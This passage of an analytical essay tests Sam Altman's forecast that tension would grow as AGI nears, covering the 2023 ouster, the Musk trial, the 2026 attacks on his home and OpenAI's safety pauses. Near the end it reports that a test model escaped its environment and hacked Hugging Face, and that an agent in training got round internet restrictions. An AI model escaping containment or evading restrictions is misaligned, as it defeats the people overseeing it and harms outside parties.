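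The evidence also gives little support to the theory that the ouster was a conflict between safety and commerce. WilmerHale ruled out product safety and the pace of development as motives, and the four directors did not behave like a united safety faction. On the weekend after the firing, they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) concluded from his testimony that "the crisis wasn't ideology" but a failure of governance. That is probably right about the firing itself, but it is less convincing about the days that followed, when directors were willing to consider handing the company to a rival and Toner told executives that OpenAI's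 destruction could be consistent with its mission.

### Conduct and circumstances

Several critics have accused Altman of steering discussion away from his own behaviour, though they were writing about his other statements, not the microcosm remark. Stanton, in *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions*, makes this complaint about an interview Altman gave after his return. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, argues that when Altman is in trouble he "often tries to change the narrative with hype".

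The objection applies to the Davos answer too. When Altman described the ouster as an instance of AGI tension, he portrayed himself and the people who accused him of dishonesty as under the same pressure, and treated their accusation as one more strange thing that happens as AGI approaches. Whether he misled the board does not depend on how stressed anyone was. He had some excuse for avoiding the subject, since WilmerHale was still investigating, but his answer replaced a question about his conduct with a point about everybody's circumstances.

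He admitted more when the review ended in March 2024, conceding that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that he had had problems with "various board members" and that they had disliked how he tried to remove them, adding, "Lesson learned on that." This partly confirms Toner's story, since he admits trying to remove directors but not lying to do it. He denied being "sneaky" and said that OpenAI had been moving so fast that the board "did not understand the full picture". Zvi called the denial "very clearly false" and thought it likely that Altman had lied to directors about one another to secure a majority.

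Altman gave a more conciliatory account the same month in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, where he called the ouster "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He again described circumstances, but this time mostly the strain of rapid growth. Building a company at such speed was "immensely stressful for all the players", he wrote, and "conflicts and misunderstanding abound". Fast Company Middle East noted that while he shared the blame, his praise for boards with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience" implied that the old board had lacked them.

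At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal", sixteen months after describing the people responsible as well-meaning.

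## Has the tension grown as Altman predicted?

Nearly three years passed between the Davos panel and December 2026, long enough to check Altman's forecast that stakes, stress and tension would rise as AGI came closer. More bitter fights inside OpenAI than in November 2023, or harder clashes with rivals or governments, would support the forecast, but only if they came from what AI had become able to do. A tenfold rise in a company's value also brings lawsuits and unhappy executives, whatever the company makes. By March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), about ten times the figure for the share sale planned in late 2023.

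Altman also predicted "more strange things", which is hard to get wrong because he did not say what kind of events he meant or how many to expect if he were wrong. In Fortune's interview *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell thanked him for his time after "a wild week of news", and he replied, "They're all wild now." His prediction can't be tested if every week counts as wild.

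### Preview or perfect storm

In March 2024, the month OpenAI released its summary of WilmerHale's findings, Altman discussed the ouster on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he had always thought "something crazy and explosive" would happen between OpenAI's founding and AGI, and that more might follow. He called the ouster "a preview for me" of what would happen as the stakes rose.

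One sentence before the "microcosm" remark, Altman had called the ouster "a perfect storm of weirdness", which suggests a rare coincidence rather than a sign of rising tension. He again blamed the shrunken board and the nonprofit structure, and OpenAI could fix both and reasonably expect no repeat. But if the ouster was a preview, similar trouble would come however good the board became.

Altman was more specific with Fridman than at Davos about what form the trouble would take. He said, "The road to AGI should be a giant power struggle," then corrected himself to say that he expected one but was not recommending it. This prediction is easier to check than a claim about stress, because a power struggle requires rivals who want the same thing.

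Altman also said that the ouster had helped OpenAI "build up some resilience". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it had from Altman's point of view, but thought it might have done the reverse from other people's. He did not say whose, but one obvious candidate is anyone who wanted a board able to remove OpenAI's chief executive, because changes that make a company harder to destroy can also make its chief executive harder to check. For that person, the crisis showed that even directors with a secure legal position would lose to the staff and Microsoft, and every later director knows it.

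Mowshowitz also objected to how Altman handled the crisis. Altman told Fridman that at times he had feared it would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety", and Mowshowitz asked why he had not then chosen a calmer course, such as supporting an orderly handover to a new chief executive. Altman may have believed that OpenAI would be less safe under anyone else. Still, his forecast has a gap. He treated tension as something that happens to people as AGI gets closer, but some of the tension in November 2023 came from people's decisions, including his own decision to fight for his job.

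### The "ring of power"

Altman returned to the theme in a blog post on 10 April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house at 3:45 in the morning. It bounced off and hurt nobody. He wrote that OpenAI's founders had known how large the stakes were, and that "personal disagreements between well-meaning people I cared about would be amplified greatly". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the passage, along with his admission that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the previous board.

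This claim is more modest than the one he made at Davos, and more believable. If AGI amplifies disagreements, they can be about anything at first, including a chief executive's honesty.

Elsewhere in the post, Altman went much further. To explain "so much Shakespearean drama between the companies in our field", he wrote that "once you see AGI you can't unsee it". He compared the struggle over AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", a reference to the ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most of those who touch it. He added that the ring was the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'" rather than AGI itself, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*.

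At Davos in January 2024, Altman blamed stress for people's odd behaviour and recommended preparation and resilience. In April 2026 he blamed ambition, and the only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", as The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes him.

The new explanation fits rivalry between AI companies better than it fits the ouster. The directors who fired Altman were hardly trying to gain control of AGI, since within days they were discussing the merger with Anthropic. They complained that Altman resisted oversight, so a critic could fairly say that he was the one tempted by the prospect of controlling AGI in November 2023, if anyone was.

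Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". PC Gamer wondered why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder if the aim was to democratise AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* condemned the attack and granted that his predictions about AI "look increasingly prescient", but found his call for calm unconvincing because he had spent a decade warning about AI and his company was using its resources to fight democratic oversight. Platformer also argued that the people building AI had helped create the public's dislike of it. If that is right, Altman has helped cause some of the tension he predicted.

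### Altman on strain and fear

Altman has given mixed evidence about his own stress. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had not had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched (Roytburg, 2025, *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year before the ouster, so by this account his poor sleep began with the release of a popular product. Roytburg described him as haunted by the scale of his creation, which points to its popularity at least as much as to AGI.

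A year later, Altman sounded calmer about himself and more worried about the technology. He told Shontell that he had had almost a decade to prepare and was "mostly grateful" to see more people grappling with the issues. The interview's headline quotes him as saying, "You get used to anything," and people who get used to strain do not keep feeling more of it, even if the danger grows.

In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman says "We are just sailing in unknown waters" because models are becoming superhuman in many of their abilities. On 15 September he appeared at a Salesforce conference with Marc Benioff, who had also been on the Davos panel. Altman said there was a real fear that some AI companies could get too much power, and that "the world is right to be afraid of this". Benioff asked why the alarm had risen in the past few days, and Altman answered that models had come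 further and faster than people expected, according to Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*. He said ChatGPT's first model "could barely carry on a conversation", whereas models now proved Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

That answer ties the fear to capability. A few weeks earlier, though, he had told TIME that "people hate data centers" and were "pretty negative on AI", which has more to do with infrastructure than with superintelligence. He also has an interest in how powerful OpenAI's models seem, since a warning about a model's power can also advertise it. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and at a preview of its new model, Astra, Altman told important customers that he expected it to invent things that matter, "a very AGI-like thing". The events of 2024 to 2026 are a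 better test of his prediction than his descriptions of them.

### Fights over safety, money and control

The first serious test inside OpenAI came in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned. He and Sutskever had led the team working on how to keep AI much smarter than people under human control. Confino (2024), citing CNBC, wrote that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike said that building such machines was "inherently dangerous" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reported that his team had also struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing resources to the team's problem. In August 2024 Altman said that at least 20% would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", a much broader category.

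Leike left because of where he thought AI was heading, so AGI was part of the dispute. But he was also competing with product teams for a scarce resource, and he was worried about machines that did not yet exist. His resignation supports the idea that expecting AGI causes conflict, but it is weak evidence about whether conflict increases as AGI gets closer.

The Musk lawsuit is weaker support. In what Fortune called a $150 billion lawsuit, Musk asked the court to remove Altman as chief executive, so Altman faced losing his job for the second time in three years. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, and he said he would appeal. Altman says the quarrel began in OpenAI's early years, when he refused to give Musk "unilateral control" of it. That fits the "ring of power" very well. But the two men fell out long before OpenAI had anything resembling AGI, and the company's enormous value is enough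 to explain why they were still fighting over it in 2026.

OpenAI also lost many executives in the summer of 2026. ThePrint lists Altman's second in command (Fidji Simo), the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer, the head of data centres, and senior safety, ethics and research staff. It does not connect the business executives' exits with AI's growing power, and executives in any industry leave companies in OpenAI's position. The company was preparing to go public, Anthropic had overtaken it in annualised revenue, and Altman admitted to "missteps" in product direction and research.

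Friction with the US government falls somewhere in between. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that tensions between OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon had escalated over the military use of AI. A month earlier, according to PC Gamer, the head of an OpenAI hardware team left over the company's government contracts, objecting to possible surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that could kill without human authorisation. People argue over such uses only once AI is good enough to be useful for them, so these disputes depend on AI's capability, but not necessarily on AGI.

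By September OpenAI was asking for more government regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, because the technology had reached "a new chapter".

The attacks on Altman's house had no parallel in 2023. The violence lasted two days in April, beginning with a Molotov cocktail and ending with gunfire. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) described the 20-year-old suspect in the first attack as an "AI doomer". The campaign group PauseAI said he had posted about 34 messages in its online forum, none of them an explicit call to violence. If he acted out of fear of AI, the attack reflects the kind of tension Altman predicted, and that tension has spread well beyond the people who build the technology. However, this evidence rests on one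 man who has only been accused, and ThePrint gives no motive for the gunfire.

### Two pauses and three dismissals

The best evidence for the forecast comes from the second half of 2026. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its AI development for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. The company said the accompanying safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the hack had made them more urgent. It also cited a separate cause, that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing once a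 model crossed that threshold. The threshold is based on what a model can do, so the pause is more clearly linked to capability than any other event in these years.

The second pause began after an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked. Part of the cause was an ordinary security hole, but it took a capable agent to find and exploit it.

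Both pauses show that the stakes had risen, but they are weaker evidence of rising tension between people. In August OpenAI followed a written rule, and in September it stopped work, made repairs and started again after 11 days. Nobody lost their job in either pause, as far as OpenAI has said, and no employees threatened to walk out. The 2023 ouster, which happened because the directors could not trust their chief executive, also gave no hint that OpenAI would pause work in 2026 because it could not trust its models.

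Conflict among people did follow. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

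The dispute over the three dismissals resembles the ouster more than anything else since 2023, because trust and outside scrutiny were again at issue, although this time management did the firing. It was also far smaller and did not bring OpenAI close to collapse. The dispute is connected to capability because outside evaluation matters more when models are dangerous, but a company could fire people for sharing confidential material at any level of technology.

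### Signs of calm

OpenAI has not had a worse leadership crisis since the ouster, as it should have by now if tension had simply risen with capability. Altman was still chief executive when the company released Astra in September 2026. Brockman, who had quit on the day Altman was fired, was its president and the public face of the launch, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. They led OpenAI while its models went from writing passable essays to solving famous mathematical problems. Altman could say that this is the resilience he talked about in 2024. He may be right, but then he could count a crisis as support for his forecast of tension or calm as support for his advice about preparing for it.

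Rival companies have also cooperated more than a "giant power struggle" would suggest. All the leading ones signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But they still criticised one another. After Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for a pause, and neither company stopped work altogether.

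Anthropic also had dissenters. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. Umoh (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's proposed limits depended on the whole industry adopting them. Altman told Shontell that the leading companies were discussing joint action, but he told Benioff that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do.
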